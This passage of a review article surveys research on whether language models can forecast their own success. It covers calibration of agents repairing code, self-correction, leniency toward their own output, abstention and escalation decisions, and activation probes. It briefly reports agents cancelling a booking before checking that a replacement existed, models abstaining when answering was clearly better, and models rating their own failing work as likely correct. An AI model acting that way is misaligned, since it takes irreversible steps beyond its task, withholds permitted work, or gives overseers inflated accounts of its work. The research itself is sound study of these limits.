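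All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. The researchers also calculated AUROC after each call, using the last forecast for any run that had already ended. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. These models quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve, which helped separate successes from failures, but then slowly became confident about the tasks they would fail too. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the solution they had submitted. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked, but only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than after their first call.

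Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better, because reasoning training might teach a model to notice when its attempt is going wrong. They tested two reasoning models from each company, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and allowed them to reason. These models were no better than the other models at predicting success, and some were worse.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why Claude's confidence fell in one and rose in the other. They used different Claude models, and the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are harder. Kaddour and colleagues also had a separate agent read the record, with a prompt that asked about signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent itself while it worked.

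### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried to make agents more critical when reviewing finished patches. They told the agents to find problems, such as gaps and edge cases, before estimating the chance of success, instead of asking them whether a patch was correct. One patch that failed was supposed to make a new identifier available through the search function of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a one-line addition that matched the way the code handled other identifiers, and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced what happened to the data afterwards, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and estimated 25%.

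Looking for bugs lowered the mean forecast by 12 to 15 points for each model. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lowering every overconfident forecast by the same amount also improves calibration, so these improvements don't necessarily mean that the reviewers found more bugs. The researchers therefore compared how much the forecasts fell for patches that passed the tests and patches that failed. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points for passing patches and 12 for failing ones, so the prompt lowered them about equally whether or not the patch worked. Platt scaling of its original forecasts improved calibration more than the prompt did. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for passing patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that these two models found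 real faults. However, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

Another way to check a forecast is to ask several models, but these models tended to make the same mistake. Before the attempt, all three agreed on whether success was more likely than failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so nearly all of the shared predictions must have been of success. If a shared prediction of success counts as right only when all three models solve the task, at most 22 could have been right, because Gemini solved only 22 tasks.

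When the agents looked for bugs, all three predicted success on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. Per 100 tasks, that is about 17 correct unanimous predictions instead of 11, and 27 wrong ones instead of 76. The prompt may not explain all of the improvement, because the agents looking for bugs had also seen the finished patches. Either way, agreement among three leading models that a task would succeed was weak evidence that it would.

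### Finding, locating and repairing a mistake

An overseer can tell from a low forecast that something may be wrong, but not what the problem is. To improve its work, a model has to notice that there is a mistake, find where it is and fix it. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

Researchers first studied finding and fixing errors together, as "self-correction". In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models generally failed to improve their answers by reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. A review of the evidence, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers had worked on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning,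 and on a few tasks unusually suited to it. Tyen and colleagues (2024) concluded that the main obstacle was finding the error, because models could fix a mistake when told where it was but could not find it themselves.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separately measured how well models notice their mistakes and how well they fix them. Three older models each attempted 500 arithmetic word problems, and Li then tested each model on the problems it got wrong.

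| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Recognized as wrong | 82% | 10% | 57% |
| Corrected when asked to check | 27% | 29% | 17% |
| Corrected when also given the model's own guess at the location | 15% | 13% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 solutions but recognized only 15 as wrong. This is possible because a model asked to check its work may solve the problem again and get a different answer. GPT-3.5, by contrast, recognized most of its wrong solutions but corrected few of them. Its high recognition rate is weak evidence that it can spot mistakes, because Li measured recognition only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

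When Li gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku their own guesses about where the error was, the models corrected about half as many solutions as they did without them. Bad guesses could explain this by directing the models to the wrong step. DeepSeek-Chat went from 5 corrections to 8, but it had made only 30 errors, too few to show whether the guesses helped.

Newer studies confirm that locating an error is hard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested models as monitors of written solutions, 107 of which contained an error. The monitors missed 38% of the faulty solutions and identified the step with the first error in only 26%. When they were given the correct answer, they missed only 17% and identified the step in 38%. But they also blamed a step after the real mistake more often, in 35% of cases instead of 21%. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped before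 reaching the first error.

Models make the same kind of error with their own reasoning. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that look for a mistake in unstructured reasoning tend to place it too late. A system that restarts from that point then keeps the original mistake. Models located errors better when they had written their reasoning as a series of separate thoughts. An improvement loop faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. It has to trace a failed task back to the weakness that caused it, or it may repair only a consequence of that weakness.

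### Errors in one's own work and in others'

A model may overlook mistakes because it wrote them. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which is reasonable because GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment. Forecasts were too high whichever model judged and whichever wrote the patch, so a preference for one's own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

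However, these judges saw every patch in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge their work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. Models wrote patches for software issues and then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. When a model saw the patch in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, its ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the original conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose most for the incorrect patches.

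The effect depended on the patch appearing as the model's own earlier output. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. The effect also mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's patch with another model's, so a developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on other models' code would overestimate how well it reviews its own. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

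The AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The tasks were different, and Khullar and colleagues supplied the relevant files, so the drop within their study is more informative than the 0.99 itself. The drop also helps in comparing the two studies of agents at work. Kaddour and colleagues used a new agent as reviewer, which is the more favourable arrangement, and still found severe overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent in its own conversation, which may have contributed to the growing confidence of the Sonnet models. They could test this by giving the same records to a new copy of each model.

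To find out whether models can correct errors that they overlook in their own work, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. In one version, the error was in the user's message. In the other, it was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

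The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning. At that average, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the user made the error would reach it in only about 28% when the error was in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since the examples used to train ordinary assistants rarely show anyone correcting a mistake.

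The planted errors exaggerate how much models could gain from treating their own work as someone else's. Many were mistakes the model would never have made, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models knew enough to catch at least that share, but they may have missed many of the others because they didn't know the right answer.

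Tsui's main test didn't ask the models to check anything, but Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) added such a request in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a false claim in a model's earlier reasoning and told it to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory before making the same request. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the error in an arithmetic problem when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when it also appeared as a memory entry. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one of these additions significantly increased how often the model pointed out the error, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct the error without a request.

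Chen and colleagues also tested whether repetition alone had drawn attention to the claim. Repeating it inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Warning the model that its arithmetic might be wrong reduced the rate from 17% to zero. Models that already pointed out most errors had less room to improve, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, caught every error under every label in a small test.

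The study counted an error as caught only if the model explicitly rejected it. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and relabelling the claim made no significant difference to their final answers. Correcting an error without mentioning it is enough for a user who only wants the answer, but an overseer who reads the reasoning to find the model's weaknesses would not learn of the error. Relabelling also requires someone to know which claim is false, so someone still has to find the errors first.

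### Confidence within a chain of reasoning

Some systems ask a model to state its confidence after every reasoning step, so that the system can return to an earlier step when confidence falls. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, October 2026) reported that four small open models, with between 7 and 15 billion parameters, gave almost no warning of their own mistakes. The models solved mathematics problems step by step, and after each step they stated their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct.

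Theron selected problems that each model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. Claude picked the same step as human labelers 85% of the time in a check. At the step with the error, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

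Counting the steps alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7, so Theron removed the effect of length by comparing only steps at the same position in different solutions. The models' stated confidence then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

The models' confidence rarely fell after a mistake, but they reached the correct answer more often when Theron lowered it for them. Theron cut each solution off after the first error, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The lower figure increased the share of correct final answers from 21% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 11% to 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 8% for Mistral-7B and from 2% to 25% for Phi-4. Adding an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50% brought the best result to 39%, so most of the errors remained.

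Doubt also does harm when there is no mistake. After a correct step, a stated confidence of 10% made models abandon good reasoning, and with the added instruction Llama's success rate fell from 76% to 53%. An outside monitor that triggers such doubt therefore has to be right often enough to do more good than harm. Suppose a share π of its warnings are correct, each correct warning raises the chance of success by G, and each false one lowers it by L. The monitor helps if

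πG > (1 − π)L, or π > L / (G + L).

For Llama, G was 15.9 points and L was 22.8, so at least 59% of the warnings would have to be correct. Qwen would need only 28%, because false warnings did it less harm, and Mistral would need 81%.

Drops in Llama's own confidence would probably not meet the model's threshold, so reconsidering its work after each drop would make Llama worse on average. Its confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. If one step in ten were a first error, only about 19% of these drops would mark a real mistake.

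Theron didn't ask the same models to judge the steps in a new conversation, so it isn't clear whether they were unable to recognize the mistakes or only failed to report them while writing. The results may not apply to larger models or reasoning models, which Theron didn't test. Later experiments show that training can improve step-by-step confidence.

A model can't find some mistakes by checking its reasoning, because it lacks a fact it doesn't know it needs. Contracts and technical manuals, for example, often define a familiar word in an unusual way, and a model that sees only part of the document may miss the definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three models questions about such passages with and without the definition. Without it, the models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither their consistency nor their stated confidence reliably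 revealed the error. However, a small open model that had the answer key could rank the questions by how likely larger models were to get them wrong. An improvement loop that looks for weaknesses only where the model expresses doubt or answers inconsistently would miss many of these errors. Comparing the model's answers with the full document could reveal them.

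## Experiments in which the model must act on its forecast

A forecast of failure is useful only if it changes what happens next. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which a model can decline a task, leave a question unanswered or pass the work on, and is penalized for a wrong choice. A model can do badly in these experiments because its forecasts are inaccurate or because it doesn't act on accurate ones.

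### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose a success earns a reward *r*, a failure costs *c*, and declining earns nothing. An attempt with a chance of success *p* then earns *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*r* + *c*).

If a failure loses as much as a success earns, the model should attempt a task only when it forecasts a chance of success above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if a failure loses nine times as much.

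Over many offers, profit also depends on the mix of tasks. Let *f* be the share of tasks the model can solve, TPR (true positive rate) the share of those that it accepts, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of the unsolvable tasks that it accepts. The average profit per offer is

*f* · TPR · *r* − (1 − *f*) · FPR · *c*.

The forum post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan et al., 2025) works through an example using forecasts for single programming tasks, with *f* set to 0.5 and both *r* and *c* set to 1. A model that forecast perfectly would accept exactly the solvable tasks and earn 0.5 per offer. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that, if it acted on its stated forecasts, it would accept every task, fail half the time and earn 0. When the researchers used its actual results to choose a better threshold, it earned about 0.1. With these values, profit is half the difference between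 TPR and FPR, so even at the best threshold the model accepted only about 20 percentage points more of the solvable tasks than of the unsolvable ones.

Weak discrimination like this increases profit only when the mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks is fairly even. Suppose a model accepts 60% of solvable tasks and 40% of unsolvable ones. If *f* is the fraction of tasks that are solvable, its profit is 0.6*f* − 0.4(1 − *f*), or *f* − 0.4. The model would do better to decline everything if fewer than 40% of the tasks are solvable, and to accept everything if more than 60% are. A model can change its threshold to suit the mix, but in the forum post's results, models still beat both policies only when the solvable fraction was in a fairly narrow middle range.

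### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues applied the threshold themselves in the post, but in their later study they let the models decide. They offered each model contracts to write Python functions, in series of nine. Each contract paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for code that failed. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined the contract, and wrote the code if it had accepted. It could see all its earlier contracts, submissions and results, and the researchers told it in the prompt to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The 512 series covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all the contracts were solvable.

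Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but only about half by the fifth. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, though their AUROC improved only slightly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn about nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

Declining more contracts helps only if a model can tell which ones it is likely to fail. A model that rejects half the contracts at random has equal TPR and FPR, so it earns 0, just like a model that accepts them all. The Sonnet models could already tell the tasks apart to some extent, but this did not help while they accepted nearly every contract. Experiencing failure made them selective enough to benefit from this ability. But they could learn only that they were accepting too many contracts, because a model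 that declined one never found out whether it would have succeeded.

To give every model the same odds, the researchers used only tasks that all the models had solved (271) or all had failed (193). A model could therefore choose well by judging which tasks are hard for language models in general, which requires less self-knowledge than judging which are hard for it in particular.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions were rational given the models' inflated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so if *u*(*w*) is the value of having *w* dollars and *p* is the threshold,

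*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

A model with a threshold of 80%, for example, behaves as if losing its first dollar mattered four times as much as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse in this sense, which explains why a small drop in confidence made some of them decline many more contracts.

This is weaker evidence of rationality than it seems. The models wrote the probability and then the decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed the probability only because the model had just written it. The apparent risk aversion could also be a correction for overconfidence. If tasks rated 80% succeed half the time, and a success gains as much as a failure loses, then 80% is the right threshold for a risk-neutral model.

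### Whether higher stakes change the decision

The contracts always had the same payoffs, so they could not show whether a model becomes more careful when the penalty for failure is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and abstaining scored zero. With a penalty of 10, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 91%. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99%. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, almost never abstained at any penalty, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide.

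The researchers then applied the threshold on the models' behalf, using the confidence the models had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano improved most, with its penalty-adjusted score rising from −0.69 to just under 0. But all ten still scored below 0, the score a model would get by abstaining from every question. Their scores rose because they answered fewer questions, and their stated confidence was not good enough to pick out the questions worth answering.

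The wording of a prompt can affect how often models abstain far more than the confidence threshold they are given for answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) in November 2026, using prompts that stated the threshold directly. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, models sometimes declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same.

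Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees a consistent response, but it requires suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the outside threshold did worse at 75% than adding the "I abstain" line.

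There is also evidence that confidence influences decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of four models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Low initial confidence predicted abstention much better than other features of the questions did. Artificially raising Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal made it abstain less often, and lowering the signal made it abstain more often. The models also abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but the thresholds they applied were often wrong. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered them all.

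These results fit together if models do tend to abstain where they are less sure, but the point at which they start abstaining is mostly a habit that differs greatly between models. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a loan application would be approved, and gave them a simple rule of thumb along with its accuracy. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the stated accuracy was above about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%.

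The models made better choices when they reasoned about the costs. In one setting, an error cost four times as much as asking a person, so a model should have asked whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases with minimal reasoning and no mention of costs, in 76% when the prompt stated the costs, and in 87% when it was also allowed more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62% to 79%, but only with both changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen to write out the calculation, after which it chose correctly almost every time. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model had learned to apply the rule, not to forecast its own results.

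### Tasks that combine two skills

Forecasting should be harder when a task draws on several skills, since a model has to combine what it knows about each. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark covering 16 models and about 250,000 scored responses, tests this with a "compositional calibration error". For each task that combines two domains, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, it takes the gap between the model's predicted and actual accuracy and subtracts the same gap for the main domain alone. The error is the average of these differences over all the tasks. It ranged from 0.434 to 0.758 in the larger version of the test, which had 112 tasks, and from 0.500 to 0.943 in a smaller version with about 25.

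Every model gave the combined tasks an average chance of success above 73%, and none solved as many as 54%, so all were overconfident by at least 19 points. The figures of 43 to 94 points aren't the size of this overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large gap if each task has a single result, right or wrong. A forecast of 50%, for example, is 0.5 away from either result. If a model makes such forecasts on the combined tasks and its gap on the single domain is close to zero, its compositional error is about 0.5.

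Wang's *MIRROR* study tested whether models act on what they know about their weaknesses. Each of its 597 tasks had two parts from different domains, and for each part the model could answer by itself, use a tool or defer. The study counted a domain as weak if the model had scored below its own median there in an earlier test. The main measure was the share of parts from weak domains that the model answered by itself and got wrong.

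| Condition | Confident failures in weak domains |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 60.0% |
| Given its scores in each domain | 60.5% |
| Given its scores and told to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program enforces the choice | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no difference, and telling them to act on the scores helped a little. The large fall in confident failures in the last row is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the outside program takes weak-domain tasks away from the model, and a task the model doesn't attempt can't count as a confident failure. The fall is also smaller in one sensitivity analysis, from 51.6% to 24.2%, or about half instead of three-quarters.

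A fairer measure is the share of work that ends up correct. The program handed off about half the parts, and the model would have got 39% of those right. When tested, the people and tools that received such work were right only 50% of the time. At that rate, the share of correct results rose from 37% to 47%. Handing off half the parts at random would have raised it to about 44%, so choosing the weak domains accounts for less than half of the gain. Possible errors in the answer keys make these results less certain, since a checking model flagged 18% of the tasks in the main analysis as possibly faulty.

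Wang concludes that models need outside control more than better self-knowledge. But the outside program used scores from a 5,000-question test, not the models' own forecasts, so its success shows the value of a measured track record.

### Turning a forecast into a price

If several agents could do a job, each could bid for it, and the bids would depend on their forecasts. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, simulated this in April 2026 with 93 software repairs and six models. A failure cost $2, so a model should accept any price above

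(running cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

The same decision rule gives the lowest reward a model should accept. The models succeeded on 75% to 81% of the tasks, but their mean forecasts ranged from 61% for GPT-5-mini to 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Ignoring the running cost, a model that forecasts a 93% chance of success should accept as little as $0.15, while one that forecasts 63%, GPT-5.2's average, should ask for at least $1.17. The buyer never offered more than $1. Gemini 3 Pro won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won only 5%, although they solved the same share of the tasks.

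GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5-mini were underconfident, unlike the models in most experiments with single tasks. Their forecasts may have been based on the wrong conditions, because the request referred to "one attempt" and didn't mention that the model could run tests and revise its code. GPT-5.2 predicted that it would use about 2,900 tokens but used about 25,000, as if its forecast were for writing the repair in a single reply.

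Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model its success rate and average forecast on the other tasks. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A track record can correct a model's general level of confidence without helping it predict which tasks it will fail.

Correcting models' general level of confidence can still help when they compete, because the most overconfident one no longer wins by default. In *Agora* (2026), an auction based on agents' raw confidence was less accurate than a strong baseline in four of five comparisons. After recalibration, the auction beat the baseline in all five.

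### Passing work on

An agent that doubts itself can pass the task to a stronger model instead of dropping it. If the stronger model succeeds with probability *q* and costs *k* more to run, passing the task on is worthwhile when

(*q* − *p*)(*r* + *c*) > *k*.

An agent's own chance of success isn't enough to decide whether to pass a task to a stronger model. A task the agent will certainly fail is not worth passing on if the stronger model will fail too, which is common because models tend to fail on the same tasks. *LEASH* (2026), which moves computer-use agents from a weak model to a strong one when a measure of uncertainty rises, acknowledges as a limitation that its measure estimates the risk that the weak agent will fail, not how much the strong one would improve the result.

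A simple confidence cut-off can work well. In *Intern-Decision* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters answered 82 of 111 hard questions correctly, and a larger model answered 99. Passing the 42 questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model raised the total to 97 correct answers, in about half the time the larger model would have needed for all 111. Passing 42 questions chosen at random would have given about 88.

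In that system, a program compared the confidence with the cut-off, but models do much worse when they must decide for themselves whether to hand over a question. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that makes each decision in a single pass. On real tasks, Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.94. But when Jev could pass the question to a stronger model, it did so for only 3 of its 40 errors. A cut-off also works poorly when an out-of-date summary in the input causes the error. For these errors the AUROC fell to 0.53, so Jev was about as confident in these wrong answers as in its right ones.

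Making a model doubt its answer leads it to call tools more often, but does little to direct those calls to the questions it would otherwise fail. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models just before they finished thinking and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The models then chose whether to answer or call a tool. They called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one, by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 53 to 70 points in two larger models. However, only 42% of the changed decisions were correct, meaning that the model called the tool where it would otherwise fail or answered where it would succeed. If the same number of decisions had been changed at random, about 40% would have been correct. The models could have ignored the inserted sentence where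 it was wrong, but they rarely did so selectively.

When an agent is partway through a task, the best moment to hand it over also depends on how much work remains. Shaikh (2026) proves in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that, under certain assumptions, the agent should hand over when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold that changes as the work proceeds. The agent has to update its estimate correctly in response to new evidence, which agents repairing software mostly failed to do.

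Sometimes an agent should stop for reasons that have nothing to do with its ability. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information from coding and database tasks to see whether agents ask for it, and reports that training improved this behaviour. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 17 models worked on pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and success at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of whether a model would stop when it should. Some agents noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available.

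## Measurements of a model's internal states

A model's activations may contain information about a coming failure that is missing from its stated confidence. Probes trained to find this information usually rank questions by likelihood of failure more accurately than the model's own statements do. It is less clear what the probes detect, because a probe can achieve a high AUROC from question difficulty alone.

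### Building a probe

In September 2025, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model a question and recorded the activations at its last token, before the model wrote anything. In each layer of the network, these activations are a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. The model then answered, and the researchers labelled the question by whether the answer was right. They averaged the activations over all the questions the model got right (μ₁) and over all those it got wrong (μ₀). The difference is the weight vector,

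*w* = μ₁ − μ₀,

which points from a typical failure towards a typical success. For a new question, the probe measures how far the activations lie in that direction from the midpoint *m* between the two averages:

score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|.

The score isn't a probability, but AUROC depends only on ranking. The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the best layer, which was usually between the middle and the end of the network. Fitting the probe on a few thousand labelled questions worked as well as using the full set of about 48,500.

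They then tested the trivia probe on other kinds of question without retraining it. For comparison, they asked each model for its confidence and trained an outside classifier on the same trivia questions. The classifier's only input was the text of the question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Outside classifier |
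|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (the training topic) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The probe beat the model's stated confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and test. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and the probe had 0.84. So most models' activations contained information missing from their stated confidence.

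Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. The probe gave these questions the lowest scores, so part of its success may come from predicting when a model would decline to answer.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the model's competence, because it transfers to new topics. But it could instead be detecting how well known the subject of a question is. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which nearly any model would know. The outside classifier is a weak test of this explanation because it was trained only on trivia questions and may not have learned how obscure a city is. A stronger test is to probe a different language model, and in the study by Ashuach and colleagues, such probes did almost as well as probes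 of the model itself.

The probe barely beat guessing on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. The researchers suggest that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently, but the probe worked well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle. A more likely explanation is that success on a long problem depends on steps the model has not yet worked through. The failure to transfer seriously limits the probe's use in an improvement loop. A probe needs graded examples of the kind of task it will judge, so it can't be relied on to find weaknesses in areas where nobody has tested the model.

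### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Training a probe directly on mathematics and code gives better results. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained such probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (February 2026), again using activations from before the model began its answer. On mathematics, their probes had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.85 for three small Qwen models.

The probes became less accurate when a model reasoned for longer. Raising GPT-OSS-20B from the lowest of its three reasoning-effort levels to the highest increased its success rate from 87% to 92%, but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same activations still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information was there in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The remaining failures were also harder to predict from the question. The AUROC of a classifier given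 only which words the question contained fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

On code, that word-based classifier did nearly as well as the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.91, and slightly better for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 0.83 against 0.81. Most of the information these probes captured about upcoming failures was therefore available from the wording of the problem.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict how hard students had found about 4,000 competition problems. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own solve rate. A model's activations therefore predicted which problems people find hard better than which ones the model would fail. The comparison somewhat understates how well the activations predict failure, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's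 solve rates from only five attempts per problem, and such noisy estimates are hard to predict. The probes still predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so they captured something beyond human difficulty.

Even a probe that mostly reads difficulty can save money. The researchers trained one for each of five model configurations and sent every question to the one with the highest value of

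*p* − λ*c*,

where *p* is the probe's forecast of success, *c* is the cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best configuration, 92%, at about 70% lower cost.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Forecasting success on a task requires different information from predicting whether a particular attempt will fail. If an agent solves a task on half its attempts, the best forecast before each attempt is 50%. A probe that uses only the question will give every attempt the same score, which is appropriate for such a forecast. But a monitor used to decide whether to stop a run has to distinguish the attempts that will fail from those that will succeed at the same task.

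A forecaster can achieve a high AUROC by predicting how hard each task is, without predicting which attempts at it will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two repairs to the Django web framework. An agent solved one on nine of ten attempts and the other on one of ten. Suppose a forecaster gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard one 10%. Of the 100 possible pairs of a success and a failure, it ranks 81 correctly, because the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one. It ties the 18 pairs from the same task and ranks one pair wrongly. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the forecaster can't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

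In general, if a share *s* of the pairs come from the same task,

AUROC = *s* · AUROC(same task) + (1 − *s*) · AUROC(different tasks).

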